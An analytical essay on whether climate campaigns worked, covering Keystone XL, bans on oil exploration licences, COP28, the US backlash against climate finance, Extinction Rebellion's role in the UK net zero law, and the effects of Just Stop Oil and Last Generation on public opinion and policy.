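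But protesters had help from Nebraska landowners, many of them conservative, who objected to the route because they feared for their water. Oil prices had also fallen by more than half by the time Obama decided. Environmental and tribal groups won delays in court by challenging the government's reviews and permits. Without those delays, TransCanada might have finished the pipeline before Biden could stop it.

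The campaign also divided the movement's allies. The Breakthrough Institute's *Climate of Extremes* warned that McKibben's approach could deepen polarization, set moderates against liberals and alienate trade unions. In 2012, a coalition of unions and environmental groups lost a member over the Keystone pipeline when the Laborers' International Union, whose members wanted the construction jobs, left.

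The victory has held only in part. On 30 April 2026 Trump signed a permit for a different pipeline, proposed by Bridger, to carry Canadian oil to Wyoming. It would connect to a Canadian line, the Prairie Connector, which would reuse about 150 kilometres of pipe laid for Keystone XL. According to The Canadian Press' *A look back at the Keystone XL pipeline drama* (2026), customers have committed to send 465,000 barrels a day through the Prairie Connector for 20 years, and its owner, South Bow, plans to make a final investment decision in 2027. Keystone XL would have carried about 830,000 barrels a day.

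On 3 December 2026 Trump signed a law to speed up large energy projects and said that Keystone XL "will now be completed". According to the Associated Press' *Fact Focus* (2026), the original version is unlikely to be built, and Trump exaggerated the jobs lost in 2021 about fiftyfold. Corbett (2026), in *‘We’ll get it done,’ Trump says of Keystone XL Pipeline*, reports that 15 Democratic senators and 46 House Democrats voted for the law. Its Democratic supporters argued that faster approval would help renewable energy, while climate campaigners thought it would mainly help fossil fuels.

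### Leakage and bans on exploration

Blocking a pipeline or an oilfield reduces emissions only if other producers do not make up the difference. Economists call this replacement leakage. When one supplier produces less oil, the price rises a little, which encourages others to produce more but also encourages consumers to use less. The share of the lost oil that the world actually stops burning is roughly:

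response of demand to price ÷ (response of demand + response of other supply)

If consumers and other producers respond equally to the higher price, other producers replace half of the cut. In 2014 Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus of the Stockholm Environment Institute estimated that each extra barrel of oil sands production enabled by Keystone XL would raise world consumption by 0.6 barrels. By that estimate, preventing a barrel would cut consumption by 0.6 barrels, and other producers would replace the other 0.4.

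The US State Department had concluded that year that Keystone XL would probably not change Canadian production much, because companies could send the oil by rail or another route. If so, the calculation would start with few lost barrels. Canadian oil output kept growing after 2015, and an enlarged pipeline to the Pacific opened in 2024. Output might have grown faster with Keystone XL, but rejecting it did not keep the oil sands in the ground.

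A few governments have gone further and stopped issuing exploration licences. France passed a law in 2017 that also ends production by 2040. Denmark, then the European Union's largest oil producer, followed in 2020 with an end date of 2050, and Ireland stopped new licences in 2021. Britain has since ended new licences for the North Sea. In 2023, 59 percent of voters in Ecuador chose to stop oil production in part of the Yasuní national park, but the government missed the one-year deadline.

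These bans spread the idea that governments should manage the decline of production, but they affect little of the world's oil. France produced only about 1 percent of the oil it used, and Danish output was already falling. None of the three largest oil producers, the United States, Saudi Arabia and Russia, has a national ban. Licensing bans also leave existing fields open, which makes them easier to adopt and to undo. New Zealand banned new offshore exploration in 2018, and a later government repealed the ban in 2025.

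### The COP28 phrase and what followed

Governments avoided naming fossil fuels in UN climate agreements for almost three decades. The Paris Agreement does not mention them. In 2021 governments agreed to reduce coal power that lacked equipment to capture its emissions, but said nothing about oil and gas as a whole.

At the COP28 conference in Dubai in December 2023, more than 100 countries wanted to phase out fossil fuels, while Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters wanted to discuss only emissions. The compromise called on countries to contribute to "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems". It named the fuels but set no date for ending their use. The phrase "energy systems" left out uses such as making plastics. The text also accepted a role for "transitional fuels", which most delegates took to mean gas.

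Oil exporters had signed an agreement that included the campaign's central idea. But small island states, climate scientists and European governments had also pressed for it, and no study isolates the divestment movement's contribution. The wording did not stop any government from approving new oilfields.

Governments have struggled to build on the phrase. At COP30 in Brazil in November 2025, more than 80 countries supported a roadmap for the transition, but the final decision did not mention fossil fuels. Brazil offered to write a voluntary roadmap instead. Colombia and the Netherlands announced a conference on the subject for April 2026, outside the UN talks, where a few countries can block a decision. In November 2026 the planned COP31 declaration failed over the same issue.

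Campaigners for a treaty to end new fossil fuel extraction named it the Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty, after the nuclear agreement of 1968. Fewer than 20 governments had endorsed it by the end of 2025, most of them small island states. International law may have helped the cause more than diplomacy has. The International Court of Justice held in a July 2025 opinion that a government's failure to protect the climate, including by granting fossil fuel exploration licences, could break international law.

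### The backlash

In 2021 Texas passed a law against financial companies that "boycott" energy companies. State pension and school funds generally have to sell their shares in companies on the state's official list of boycotters, and public bodies cannot sign most large contracts with them. The first list, in August 2022, named the American fund manager BlackRock and nine European firms. West Virginia, Oklahoma and other states passed similar laws.

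The laws had costs for the states too. The economists Daniel Garrett and Ivan Ivanov estimated that Texas towns and other public borrowers would pay an extra $300 million to $530 million in interest on bonds issued in the first eight months, because several large banks had left the market. That estimate covers both the energy law and a law Texas passed at the same time to protect the gun industry.

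Banks and insurers then retreated from their climate alliances. Most members of an insurers' alliance left in 2023 after Republican state attorneys general suggested that it might break competition law. The six largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance between early December 2024 and early January 2025, just before Trump returned to office, and the alliance closed later in 2025. Its members had promised to bring their lending into line with net zero by 2050, but not to stop lending to oil companies.

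The Texas law seems to have had a broader cause than divestment, though the word "boycott" suggests that lawmakers had divestment in mind. Texas passed it nine years after McKibben's article, but only a year after BlackRock said it would make climate change central to its investments. BlackRock was an odd example of a company boycotting the industry, since it had about $100 billion invested in Texas energy companies. Lawmakers took the law's method from a 2017 Texas law against boycotts of Israel, and Republican officials also attacked financial companies over guns and policies on racial diversity.

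Divestment was therefore probably one target among several, and the commitments of large financial companies provoked more of the backlash than students did. Conservative politicians would probably have opposed those commitments even if no university had sold a share. But the divestment campaign may have contributed indirectly. If Becht and colleagues are right to connect divestment with the later wave of net-zero pledges, the campaign helped bring about the pledges that the states attacked. Supporters who credit it with the pledges should also accept that it contributed to the backlash.

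## Extinction Rebellion and British climate law in 2019

Extinction Rebellion, a protest group launched in Britain in October 2018, demanded that the country cut its greenhouse gas emissions to net zero by 2025. In April 2019 its members blocked roads in central London for more than a week, and in June Parliament made net zero by 2050 a legal requirement. Extinction Rebellion's *XRUK Strategy for 2025-26* lists the 2050 target, which it calls "inadequate", among the results of mass protest. But two weeks before the group's launch, the government had already asked its advisers for a net zero date.

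### The 2025 demand and the alternatives

According to Extinction Rebellion's *our demands*, governments must:

- "tell the truth" by declaring a climate and ecological emergency
- halt the loss of biodiversity and cut greenhouse gas emissions to net zero by 2025
- create a citizens' assembly on climate and ecological justice, and follow its decisions

A citizens' assembly is a panel of randomly chosen people who hear from experts before deciding what to do.

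The second demand was the most extreme because of its date. In June 2019 a minister told the House of Commons that Britain had cut its emissions by 42 percent since 1990, according to Hansard (2019), the official record of debates. That was about 1.5 percentage points a year. Eliminating the other 58 points would have required much faster cuts by 2025 than by 2050:

- by 2025: 58 ÷ 6 ≈ 10 points a year
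- by 2050: 58 ÷ 31 ≈ 2 points a year

These figures leave out the emissions from making goods that Britain imports. Caroline Lucas, then the only Green MP, objected in the same debate that this made the country's record look better than it was.

More moderate groups also wanted to strengthen the existing legal target, an 80 percent cut by 2050. Zemo Partnership's *Energy Minister asks CCC whether UK should have 'net zero' CO2 target* (2018) reports that business leaders, including a group convened by Prince Charles, wanted net zero by 2050. The conservation charity WWF wanted it by 2045, 20 years later than Extinction Rebellion's date of 2025. The Committee on Climate Change, the government's independent adviser, had said that limiting warming to 1.5 °C would require Britain to cut emissions by 86 to 96 percent by 2050 and to reach net zero at some point. In 2019 it recommended net zero by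 2050, which ministers described as the earliest possible date.

### The request that preceded the protests

Ministers had accepted the principle of a net zero law years before the blockades. In March 2016 the energy minister, Andrea Leadsom, said the government believed it would need one (Evans 2018, *Government asks when UK should hit net-zero emissions*). In April 2018 a later energy minister, Claire Perry, announced that she would ask the committee what the Paris Agreement meant for Britain's targets. She sent the request a week after the IPCC published its report on 1.5 °C. Her letter, published by her department, BEIS (2018), asked for possible net zero dates and for a reply by the end of March 2019.

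| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 April 2018 | Perry announces that she will seek advice |
| 15 October 2018 | Perry asks the committee for a net zero date |
| 31 October 2018 | Extinction Rebellion launches outside Parliament |
| 17 November 2018 | The group blocks five London bridges |
| 15 to 25 April 2019 | The group occupies sites in central London, and police make more than 1,000 arrests |
| 1 May 2019 | The Commons declares a climate emergency |
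| 2 May 2019 | The committee recommends net zero by 2050 |
| 12 June 2019 | The government puts the new target before Parliament |
| 24 June 2019 | The Commons approves it |
| 26 June 2019 | The Lords approve it |

Extinction Rebellion therefore cannot have caused the request. The April blockades probably did not shape the advice either, because it was originally due before they began.

The protests could still have affected how the government responded to the advice. Evans reports that the prime minister's office and the Treasury had resisted including Perry's announcement in her April 2018 speech. Bloomberg's *U.K. Adopts Law for Net Zero Fossil Fuel Pollution by 2050* (2019) notes that the chancellor, Philip Hammond, was still worried about the cost in 2019. Yet the government acted within six weeks of receiving the advice. Chris Skidmore, the minister who presented the new target, told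 campaigners, "As a Parliament we hear you". He mentioned Greta Thunberg, David Attenborough, schoolchildren and women's institutes, but not Extinction Rebellion. The omission is weak evidence against the group's influence, since a Conservative minister had good reason not to credit people who had just broken the law.

The government also had strong reasons to accept the committee's advice even without the blockades. According to Evans, no government had ever rejected the committee's recommendations on the level of its carbon budgets, the five-yearly limits on British emissions. Polling in April 2018 had already found majorities for net zero among the public and Conservative voters. Because renewable energy had become cheaper, the committee put the cost of net zero at 1 to 2 percent of national income in 2050, the same as Parliament had accepted for the 80 percent target. Theresa May was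 about to leave office as prime minister, and Bloomberg describes the law as something she could point to as a legacy. Britain would probably have adopted a net zero target within a few years anyway, so the protests' most plausible contribution was to speed up its adoption.

### The emergency motion

The protesters can more plausibly take credit for the emergency declaration, which was their first demand, but they were not the only influence on it. In PoliticsHome's *Sue Hayman*, Labour's environment spokeswoman recalls asking the government to declare an emergency because many councils were already doing so. When ministers did not agree, Labour brought its own motion, which the Commons debated six days after the blockades ended. In her speech, *Climate Emergency Debate*, Lucas credited Extinction Rebellion, the school strikers and Thunberg.

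The environment secretary, Michael Gove, accepted that the situation was an emergency (Hansard, *Environment and Climate Change*, 2019). The motion passed without a formal vote (UK Parliament, *The most important issue of our time*, 2019). It was not binding and called for net zero "before 2050" (Hansard, *Environment and Climate Change Debate*, 2019), so MPs could adopt Extinction Rebellion's language without supporting its target date.

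The third demand had a similar result. Six parliamentary committees set up Climate Assembly UK, whose 108 members met in 2020. But the assembly could only advise, and it was asked how Britain should reach net zero by 2050, not whether it should do so sooner.

### Public opinion in spring 2019

Concern about the environment rose quickly during the protests. *Guest post* (Barasi 2019), an analysis for Carbon Brief, compares YouGov polls that asked people to choose the three most important issues facing the country. The share choosing the environment was 9 percent in late 2017, 17 percent just before the April blockades and 24 percent a few days after they ended. About half of the increase came before the blockades, but the jump in April was unusually fast. In a study of 2006 to 2014, Barasi had found only one similar jump, after severe floods in the winter of 2013–14.

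Berglund and colleagues counted more than 4,000 mentions of Extinction Rebellion in British print media in April 2019. But the BBC also broadcast a climate documentary by Attenborough during the protests, and Thunberg visited London, so the polls cannot show how much of the increase the blockades caused.

*Do protests influence environmental attitudes?* (Kountouris and Williams, 2022) uses data from Understanding Society, a large national survey with interviews throughout the year. The interview dates were unrelated to the protest, so people interviewed shortly before it should resemble those interviewed shortly after. Those interviewed after were less likely to oppose environmental policies and green behaviour, but also less willing to pay extra for environmentally friendly products. The study found no sign that the protest had put people off sustainable lifestyles or changed how severe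 or imminent they thought the environmental crisis was. This method rules out slow trends as an explanation better than ordinary polls do, but it cannot separate the effect of the protest from the effects of the documentary and Thunberg's visit.

Kenward and Brick (2024), in *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom*, combined a survey with an experiment. They surveyed 832 people before the April protest and 442 of them again afterwards. The share who had heard of Extinction Rebellion rose from 9 to 50 percent. Environmental concern rose by 0.16 standard deviations, a small effect. Views on disruptive protest became more polarised, but average support for it did not fall.

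In the experiment, 1,441 other people saw a BBC report on the protest, a *Daily Mail* article about it, a video by the group or an unrelated BBC report about Shakespeare's house. None of the protest coverage increased average concern about the environment. The group's video increased dissatisfaction with the government's climate record, and both that video and the BBC report on the protest increased support for disruption. The *Daily Mail* article slightly reduced people's intentions to take part in activism.

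Kenward and Brick conclude that the protest probably caused some of the national rise in concern, but their results give this only limited support. In the survey, concern did not rise more among people who had learned about the group than among those who had not. But a few minutes of coverage in an experiment cannot reproduce the effect of more than a week of national news. Kenward had taken part in the protest, and Extinction Rebellion commissioned the data, though the researchers registered their main methods before analysing it.

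A study by a researcher named Kirby, reported in The Independent, found that surges in protest led to more public attention to the environment in the following months. The number of protesters appeared to matter more than disruption, which Kirby measured by the number of arrests. If so, the school strikes and legal marches may account for much of the effect that people attribute to the blockades.

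Barasi cites a Sky Data poll in which 60 percent approved of the 2025 target, which mainstream proposals did not include. But in another Sky Data poll, only 28 percent said they would drive significantly less, and the same share said they would fly significantly less. Approval of the target therefore did not show that people would accept the changes it required. ComRes (2019) found soon after the blockades that people liked the group's methods less than its cause, and in a later YouGov poll, 53 percent said the methods generally went too far.

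### Canning Town

Even Extinction Rebellion's critics thought it had started well. Policy Exchange, a British think tank, said in its hostile July 2019 report *Extremism Rebellion* that the group's "honeymoon" needed to end.

On 17 October, during another series of protests, members of the group climbed onto the roof of an underground train at Canning Town in east London in the morning rush hour. Commuters dragged protesters off and attacked one of them. The target was a poor choice because electric trains are a cleaner alternative to driving and many of the passengers were working-class people going to work. Most members who had answered an internal poll opposed disrupting the Underground.

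The episode also reinforced a damaging image of the protesters as privileged. Research described by Aston University found that participants in the group's major 2019 protests were overwhelmingly middle class, and 85 percent had degrees. *Radical tactics are likely to help the climate movement, not hurt it*, a Waging Nonviolence essay by the head of the research group Social Change Lab, generally defends disruptive protest. But it says the train action probably harmed the group's goals, and perhaps the wider climate movement, by making activists look privileged. This is plausible, though the essay offers no polling on the incident.

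### The end of public disruption

At the start of 2023, Extinction Rebellion announced in a statement titled "We Quit" that it would stop using public disruption as its main tactic. It later explained in a strategy document that disrupting "a largely sympathetic public" was no longer effective. The group could also no longer gather enough people to do it safely, and a 2023 law increased the legal risks for protesters.

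That April it held a four-day legal demonstration in London called "The Big One". More than 200 organisations backed it, including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, so giving up disruption made it easier for moderate groups to support Extinction Rebellion. The group had hoped for 100,000 people, and tens of thousands came. But Berglund and colleagues found that Just Stop Oil's disruptive protests got more press coverage that month, even though The Big One drew at least a hundred times as many people as the largest of them.

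Extinction Rebellion has since dropped the 2025 date, and its *Our Demands* now calls on every part of society to "act now" to reach net zero. The strategy document says that the 2025 demand would not be met. It also reports that only 12 percent of people surveyed could match the group to its mission statement.

### What moderates gained, and what happened to the consensus

Moderates gained a stronger law, but its 2050 target was 25 years later than the 2025 target Extinction Rebellion demanded. The 2025 demand may have made 2050 look reasonable by contrast, but business leaders had already backed 2050 before the group's launch. A positive radical flank effect is therefore possible but hard to establish. The evidence is better that the blockades drew attention to climate change when the government had to decide.

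All the main parties supported the new target, and the Commons approved it without a vote after a debate limited to 90 minutes. But some of the later objections were already being raised. Kemi Badenoch, then a Conservative backbencher, asked how the government would make the plan affordable, and a Labour MP asked why there was no impact assessment. UK Parliament's *Climate Change Act 2008 (2050 Target Amendment) Order 2019* (2019) records that the Lords voted 155 to 116 to support the aim while regretting the lack of detail and proper scrutiny.

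The consensus later broke down. In September 2023 the Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, delayed a ban on new petrol and diesel cars. Kemi Badenoch, who became party leader in 2024, said in March 2025 that reaching net zero by 2050 was impossible without a serious fall in living standards. That October she promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, which contains the target. Reform UK, a right-wing party then leading in the polls, also wanted to abandon net zero. At the start of 2026 Labour, in government since 2024, still kept the target.

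Higher energy prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and competition from Reform probably explain the Conservatives' change better than Extinction Rebellion does, since the group had already given up mass disruption. The net zero target may also have helped opponents of climate policy. Berglund and colleagues cite research arguing that net zero sounded like a rapid transformation and became associated with a technocratic elite, which made climate policy easier to campaign against.

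## Just Stop Oil and Last Generation

As Extinction Rebellion gave up public disruption, smaller groups escalated it. Just Stop Oil campaigned in Britain from 2022 to 2025, and Last Generation (*Letzte Generation*) used similar methods in Germany. Both were unpopular, though they asked for far less than net zero by 2025. Just Stop Oil claimed victory when it stopped its protests, and in November 2026 the British government introduced a bill to ban new oil and gas exploration licences. But Labour had begun to oppose new oilfields before the group existed. Some of the group's members were sentenced to several years in prison.

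### Modest demands, disruptive methods

Just Stop Oil wanted the government to "stop licensing all new oil, gas and coal projects". This would have let existing fields keep producing. At its launch in 2022 it also asked for an end to new consents. A company needs a licence to explore an area, then a separate consent to develop any field it finds, and decades can pass between the two. In 2024 the group went much further and demanded a treaty to end the extraction and burning of fossil fuels by 2030.

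Last Generation grew out of a hunger strike in Berlin in 2021. It first demanded a law requiring supermarkets to give away unsold food. By the end of 2022 it was asking for a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour on motorways and a permanent version of the €9 monthly ticket for local public transport that the government had tried out that summer. Neither demand was maximalist, but the group later came closer when it called for a randomly chosen council of citizens to plan an end to fossil fuels by 2030.

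The methods were much more radical. Just Stop Oil began by blocking oil terminals, then turned to roads, museums and sporting events, including Wimbledon. Last Generation members glued themselves to roads and threw mashed potato at a Monet. Research on the two groups is therefore mostly evidence about their tactics rather than their demands.

### What the public knew about Just Stop Oil

Berglund and colleagues counted mentions of Just Stop Oil in British print media over the group's three years. The group got considerably more coverage than Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth or Extinction Rebellion, but little of it was about oil. A news database classified the articles most often as "Civil Unrest", then as crime, and used the label "Tennis" almost as often as "Climate Change". Only 14 percent of the articles mentioned oil and gas licences.

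Even sympathetic newspapers lost interest in the demand. In April 2022, 19 of the 27 *Guardian* articles that mentioned the group stated its demand clearly, but in June 2023 only two of 34 did. Across all the newspapers, the share of articles that quoted an activist roughly halved between those two months.

Most people had heard of the group by July 2023. In the online survey, 83 percent of the 250 respondents had heard of it, but only 17 respondents could describe its demand. The sample did not represent the whole population, though a representative one would probably have produced a similarly low figure. A YouGov survey that summer found that 16 percent of the public viewed the group favourably, including 33 percent of Labour voters and 4 percent of Conservative voters.

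Concern about climate change stayed high throughout the campaign despite the group's unpopularity. In the YouGov survey, 82 percent of people called climate change an important issue, as did 74 percent of those who had voted Conservative in 2019.

Opinion on licences did move, at first in the wrong direction for the campaign:

| Date | Opinion on banning new licences |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | More people for a ban than against |
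| June 2023 | Evenly split |
| July 2023 | More people against a ban than for |
| February 2025 | More people for a ban, by a margin similar to May 2023 |

In these polls, 22 to 29 percent of people answered "don't know", and many of the rest may not have held firm views either. Most of the change in 2023 came from Conservative voters, while Labour and Liberal Democrat voters moved slightly towards a ban. Berglund and colleagues think Conservative ministers caused the shift by arguing that new licences would reduce dependence on Russian energy. Few people knew what Just Stop Oil wanted, so dislike of the group could hardly have turned them against the ban. But ministers kept linking the ban to Just Stop Oil, and the group's unpopularity may have made their argument more effective.

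The best evidence in the group's favour is that media attention to oil and gas licences rose after attention to the group did. Articles mentioning the licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, and coverage of the two continued to rise and fall together for some months. But Labour's plan to stop issuing licences became public in late May, and the government announced at the end of July that it would grant more than 100. Both would have made news without any protest. In the months when the group got the most coverage, coverage of licences did not rise to match.

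### The M25 blockade and Friends of the Earth

A week of Just Stop Oil protests in November 2022 allowed a direct test of the radical flank effect. From Monday to Friday, members climbed the gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, often with only one or two people on each. Social Change Lab, which knew the dates in advance, commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,741 people on the Friday before the protests and questioned 1,415 of them again in the ten days or so afterwards. Markus Ostarek and colleagues published the study in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024.

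The share of people who supported Friends of the Earth, the moderate group in the study, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had increased most tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth and to identify with it more. A link this strong would be unlikely to appear by chance.

The study's main weakness is that it had no control group, because anyone in Britain could have heard about the blockade. The COP27 climate conference in Egypt began the day before the protests and continued for a week after them, so it could on its own have improved people's opinion of environmental groups. The researchers reply that coverage of the conference should have raised support for climate policies too. That support did rise, but no more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil than among others. They take this as a sign that the protests had a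 separate effect on Friends of the Earth.

The reply is reasonable, but it does not rule out another explanation. People who happened to follow environmental news closely that fortnight would have heard more about both groups, and might have warmed to the one that was not blocking the motorway or to the one they were hearing more about. The survey may also have contributed. It asked about the two groups together, which could have sharpened the contrast, and the first interview may have led people to notice Just Stop Oil in the news.

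The effect was small in any case. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point of awareness went with a rise of 0.09 in support for Friends of the Earth:

0.21 × 0.09 ≈ 0.02

Average support rose by 0.06. If the two estimates use the same scales, greater awareness of the protesters would account for only about a third of that increase, even if the link between awareness and support were entirely causal.

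There were also faint signs of polarisation. As people heard more about Just Stop Oil, those who already identified with Friends of the Earth tended to become more supportive of climate policies and others less so, but the difference was not statistically significant. Social Change Lab polled the public about the oil terminal blockades in April 2022 and found no negative effect on support for climate policies. It suggests that those protests caused the public less trouble, and they also had a more obvious connection to oil.

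### Last Generation and Fridays for Future

A German study examined the same question over a much longer period. For *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) collected 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments from four left-leaning and four right-leaning news outlets. They wanted to know how coverage of Last Generation affected attitudes to Fridays for Future, the school strike movement, which mostly held authorised marches.

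The researchers used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to rate each text on a five-point scale from strongly against Fridays for Future to strongly in favour. On a sample of texts, its ratings agreed with those of human readers about as well as the readers agreed with each other. The researchers then compared how opinion moved after bursts of articles about Last Generation and after bursts about Fridays for Future itself. They counted a radical flank effect only where the two differed. The Fridays for Future bursts stand in for a control group, since they show how opinion moves when the moderates are in the news.

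The clearest effects appeared within 30 days. For every ten extra articles about either group, the odds that a reader's comment took a more favourable view of Fridays for Future changed as follows:

| Comments in | After coverage of Last Generation | After coverage of Fridays for Future |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning outlets | +7% | −10% |
| Right-leaning outlets | −5% | +4% |

Coverage of the radicals therefore helped the moderates among left-leaning readers and hurt them among right-leaning ones. News articles became less favourable to Fridays for Future after a run of stories about it, but stayed much the same after a run about Last Generation, so the moderates gained only by comparison. Mayrhofer and colleagues suggest that journalists tire of a moderate movement when coverage focuses on it alone. A controversy involving Fridays for Future could produce the same pattern, because it would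 lead to more articles about the movement and make them less favourable.

The gains did not last. As articles accumulated over the years, coverage of Last Generation had no distinct effect on how articles treated Fridays for Future, or on comments in right-leaning outlets. In left-leaning outlets, it slowed the growth of support for Fridays for Future among commenters. The odds of a favourable comment rose by 14 percent for every 100 articles about Fridays for Future, but by only 7 percent for every 100 about Last Generation.

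People who comment on news sites are unusually engaged and often hostile. In the right-leaning outlets, 88 percent of comments opposed Fridays for Future, although 65 percent of the articles favoured it. Some comments may have come from organised campaigns or automated accounts. The results are a poor guide to average opinion, but they are useful evidence about the people most likely to argue over a protest, whose views grew further apart.

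Earlier German protests had a more consistent effect on climate concern. *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience* (Brehm and Gruhl, 2024) used a large household survey conducted year-round. The study compared people interviewed in the two weeks before each of 17 protests with those interviewed in the two weeks after. The protests took place between 2016 and 2020, and all had reached the main evening news. Across 24,535 interviews, the share of people at all concerned about climate change rose by 1.2 percentage points, a fair amount given that 81 percent were already concerned in 2015.

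Concern rose by 1.0 points after school strikes and by 1.6 points after civil disobedience, a difference that could be due to chance. No group, including people on the right, became significantly less concerned. The effect was larger when fewer people were concerned beforehand, which suggests that protests add less once most people already are.

This result can't simply be applied to Last Generation, which did not exist until 2021. Most of the civil disobedience in the study came from Ende Gelände, which blocked coal mines and power stations. Brehm and Gruhl say their data cannot show how people react to protesters who glue themselves to roads or throw liquids at paintings. Ende Gelände interfered with the industry it opposed, whereas Last Generation mostly held up motorists. The survey also measured concern about climate change, which can rise while people's opinion of the protesters falls.

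Last Generation announced in January 2024 that it would stop gluing people to roads. A year later it split and took new names, including New Generation. The University of Hamburg's *Study of the month* cites the new name as an example of how a group can escape an established image and return attention to the issue.

### The ban on new North Sea licences

Labour's plan to issue no new licences became public in May 2023, and the Conservatives quickly tied it to Just Stop Oil. Grant Shapps, the energy secretary, called the plan "bonkers" and described Labour as the group's "political wing". Labour and Just Stop Oil did share a donor, the green energy businessman Dale Vince. Labour's leader, Keir Starmer, and its economic spokesperson, Rachel Reeves, responded by calling the protesters "pathetic".

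Labour kept the policy despite the Conservatives' attack. In its 2024 manifesto, the party promised to issue no licences to explore new fields but said it would not revoke existing ones. The attack may have changed Conservative voters' views on licences, but Labour won the July election with a large majority.

In March 2025 Just Stop Oil announced that it would end its disruptive protests, because its demand to end new licences was now government policy. If the demand still included consents to develop fields that already had licences, as it had in 2022, the claim was premature. Two large fields of this kind, Jackdaw and Rosebank, were waiting for a new decision. A Scottish court had ruled in January 2025 that the previous government had approved them unlawfully, because it had not considered the emissions from burning their oil and gas. Greenpeace and Uplift, two moderate campaign groups,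 had brought the case, and through it they had achieved more on those two fields than the protesters had.

The government approved the Jackdaw gas field on 21 October 2026. According to Reuters' *UK approves long-delayed Jackdaw gas field* (2026), the war in Iran had pushed up energy prices, and Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, said it was right to use British reserves "at a time when people are really struggling". Jackdaw should raise British gas production by about 6 percent at its peak and last up to 11 years. The Unite trade union welcomed the decision, and the leader of the Green Party called it "climate vandalism". To make the decision easier for environmentalists to accept, ministers also created a £2 billion fund to invest oil and gas revenues in cleaner energy.

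Two weeks later the government introduced the Energy Independence Bill, which would take away the North Sea regulator's power to issue new oil and gas licences (Enerdata, *The UK moves to legally ban new North Sea oil and gas*, 2026). Until then the ban had been only a policy, which any minister could have dropped. A future government could still repeal the law, as New Zealand's did, but only with a vote in Parliament.

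The ban has a large exception. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Energy reforms to cut bills and put power back in people's hands* (2026) says that new "Transitional Energy Certificates" will allow more production in areas that companies have already explored. The certificates could release about 60 million barrels of oil, roughly six weeks of British consumption. Rosebank, which also needs no new licence, may hold about five times as much. The government had still not decided on Rosebank as of 3 December, and Labour MPs were divided over it, according to PoliticsHome's *Government Taking 'Extra Time' To Get Rosebank Decision Right, Says PM* (2026).

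On the same day, the Commons approved the bill in principle by 250 votes to 84. Ayes and Noes' *Energy Independence bBill be read a second time* (2026) records that 243 Labour MPs and all five Greens who took part voted for it, while the Conservatives and the Scottish National Party voted against. The vote is a poor measure of support for the licence ban because the bill also covers household bills, landlords and community energy. The government's announcement of the debate, *Energy Secretary to protect Britain from “broken” energy system* (2026), described those other measures and did not mention the ban.

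### Why Labour adopted the ban

The timing weakens the case for crediting Just Stop Oil with the ban. Starmer opposed Cambo, a proposed oilfield near Shetland, in August 2021, six months before the group launched. The Stop Cambo campaign, supported by mainstream environmental groups, had made the field a national issue.

Expert opinion was also moving against new oil and gas. In May 2021 the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, published a route to net zero by 2050 that needed no new oil and gas fields beyond those already approved. In February 2022 the British government's climate advisers said they would support a presumption against new exploration. Denmark and Ireland had already stopped issuing licences, so Labour could copy their policy.

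Labour also gave up relatively little by promising the ban. North Sea production had been falling since the late 1990s, and any field discovered under a new licence would take years to start producing. Labour could therefore offer environmentalists a clear commitment without closing a working field. Unions with members in the industry still objected, which may be one reason the party promised to leave existing licences alone.

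Just Stop Oil may have influenced the timing or firmness of the policy. It campaigned on licences for more than a year before Labour's announcement, and it helped force both main parties to take a position on them. Berglund and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to say whether either party would have acted differently without the group. But Labour had a reason to avoid a policy that opponents could blame on people who blocked motorways. The earlier pressures are enough to explain Labour's ban, so any contribution from Just Stop Oil was probably small.

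The case also gives little support to the idea that a larger demand makes a smaller one look reasonable. Labour's policy was close to what the group was asking for, and the group made its much larger demand for a treaty after Labour had announced that policy.

### Protest laws and prison sentences

Parliament passed two laws that increased the risks of disruptive protest in England and Wales:

| Law | Main changes |
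|---|---|
| Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022 | Up to ten years in prison for causing a public nuisance, prison terms for blocking a road, and wider police powers to restrict marches |
| Public Order Act 2023 | New offences of "locking on" to people or objects and interfering with major infrastructure, court orders that can keep people away from protests, and searches without suspicion |

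The ten-year maximum was less of a change than it sounds, because judges could already, in theory, impose a life sentence for public nuisance. But long sentences for peaceful protest had been very rare.

Just Stop Oil did not cause the 2022 law, which the government proposed in March 2021 after Extinction Rebellion's blockades. Before Just Stop Oil's first protest, ministers had also tried to add to that law many of the measures later included in the 2023 law. They were responding to Insulate Britain, which had blocked the M25 in 2021. The House of Lords rejected the measures in January 2022. The government brought them back that May, after Just Stop Oil had begun protesting, and ministers repeatedly cited the group in support of them. Berglund and colleagues note that police used the new powers mainly against Just Stop Oil.

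The group's influence on a later change to police powers is clearer. In late 2022 its members began walking slowly along roads to hold up traffic. In June 2023 the home secretary, Suella Braverman, used regulations to let police restrict a march that caused "more than minor" disruption. The High Court ruled in 2024 that she had no power to do so, and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2025.

The courts also became much harsher. In April 2023 a judge sentenced two men who had climbed a bridge on the Dartford Crossing, east of London, one to three years in prison and the other to two years and seven months. In July 2024 five people received prison sentences for conspiring to cause a public nuisance. They had helped plan the M25 protests of November 2022, which had coincided with slightly more support for Friends of the Earth. Roger Hallam, a founder of both Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil,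 received five years and the others four. In March 2025 the Court of Appeal reduced his sentence to four years and the others' to between two and a half and three.

Just Stop Oil announced the end of its protests less than three weeks after that ruling. It said it was stopping because it had won on licences, but a small group with many members in prison or on trial would have struggled to continue anyway.

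Police in Bavaria held some Last Generation members for up to 30 days to prevent further protests. In May 2023, officers searched homes across Germany while investigating whether the group was a criminal organisation.

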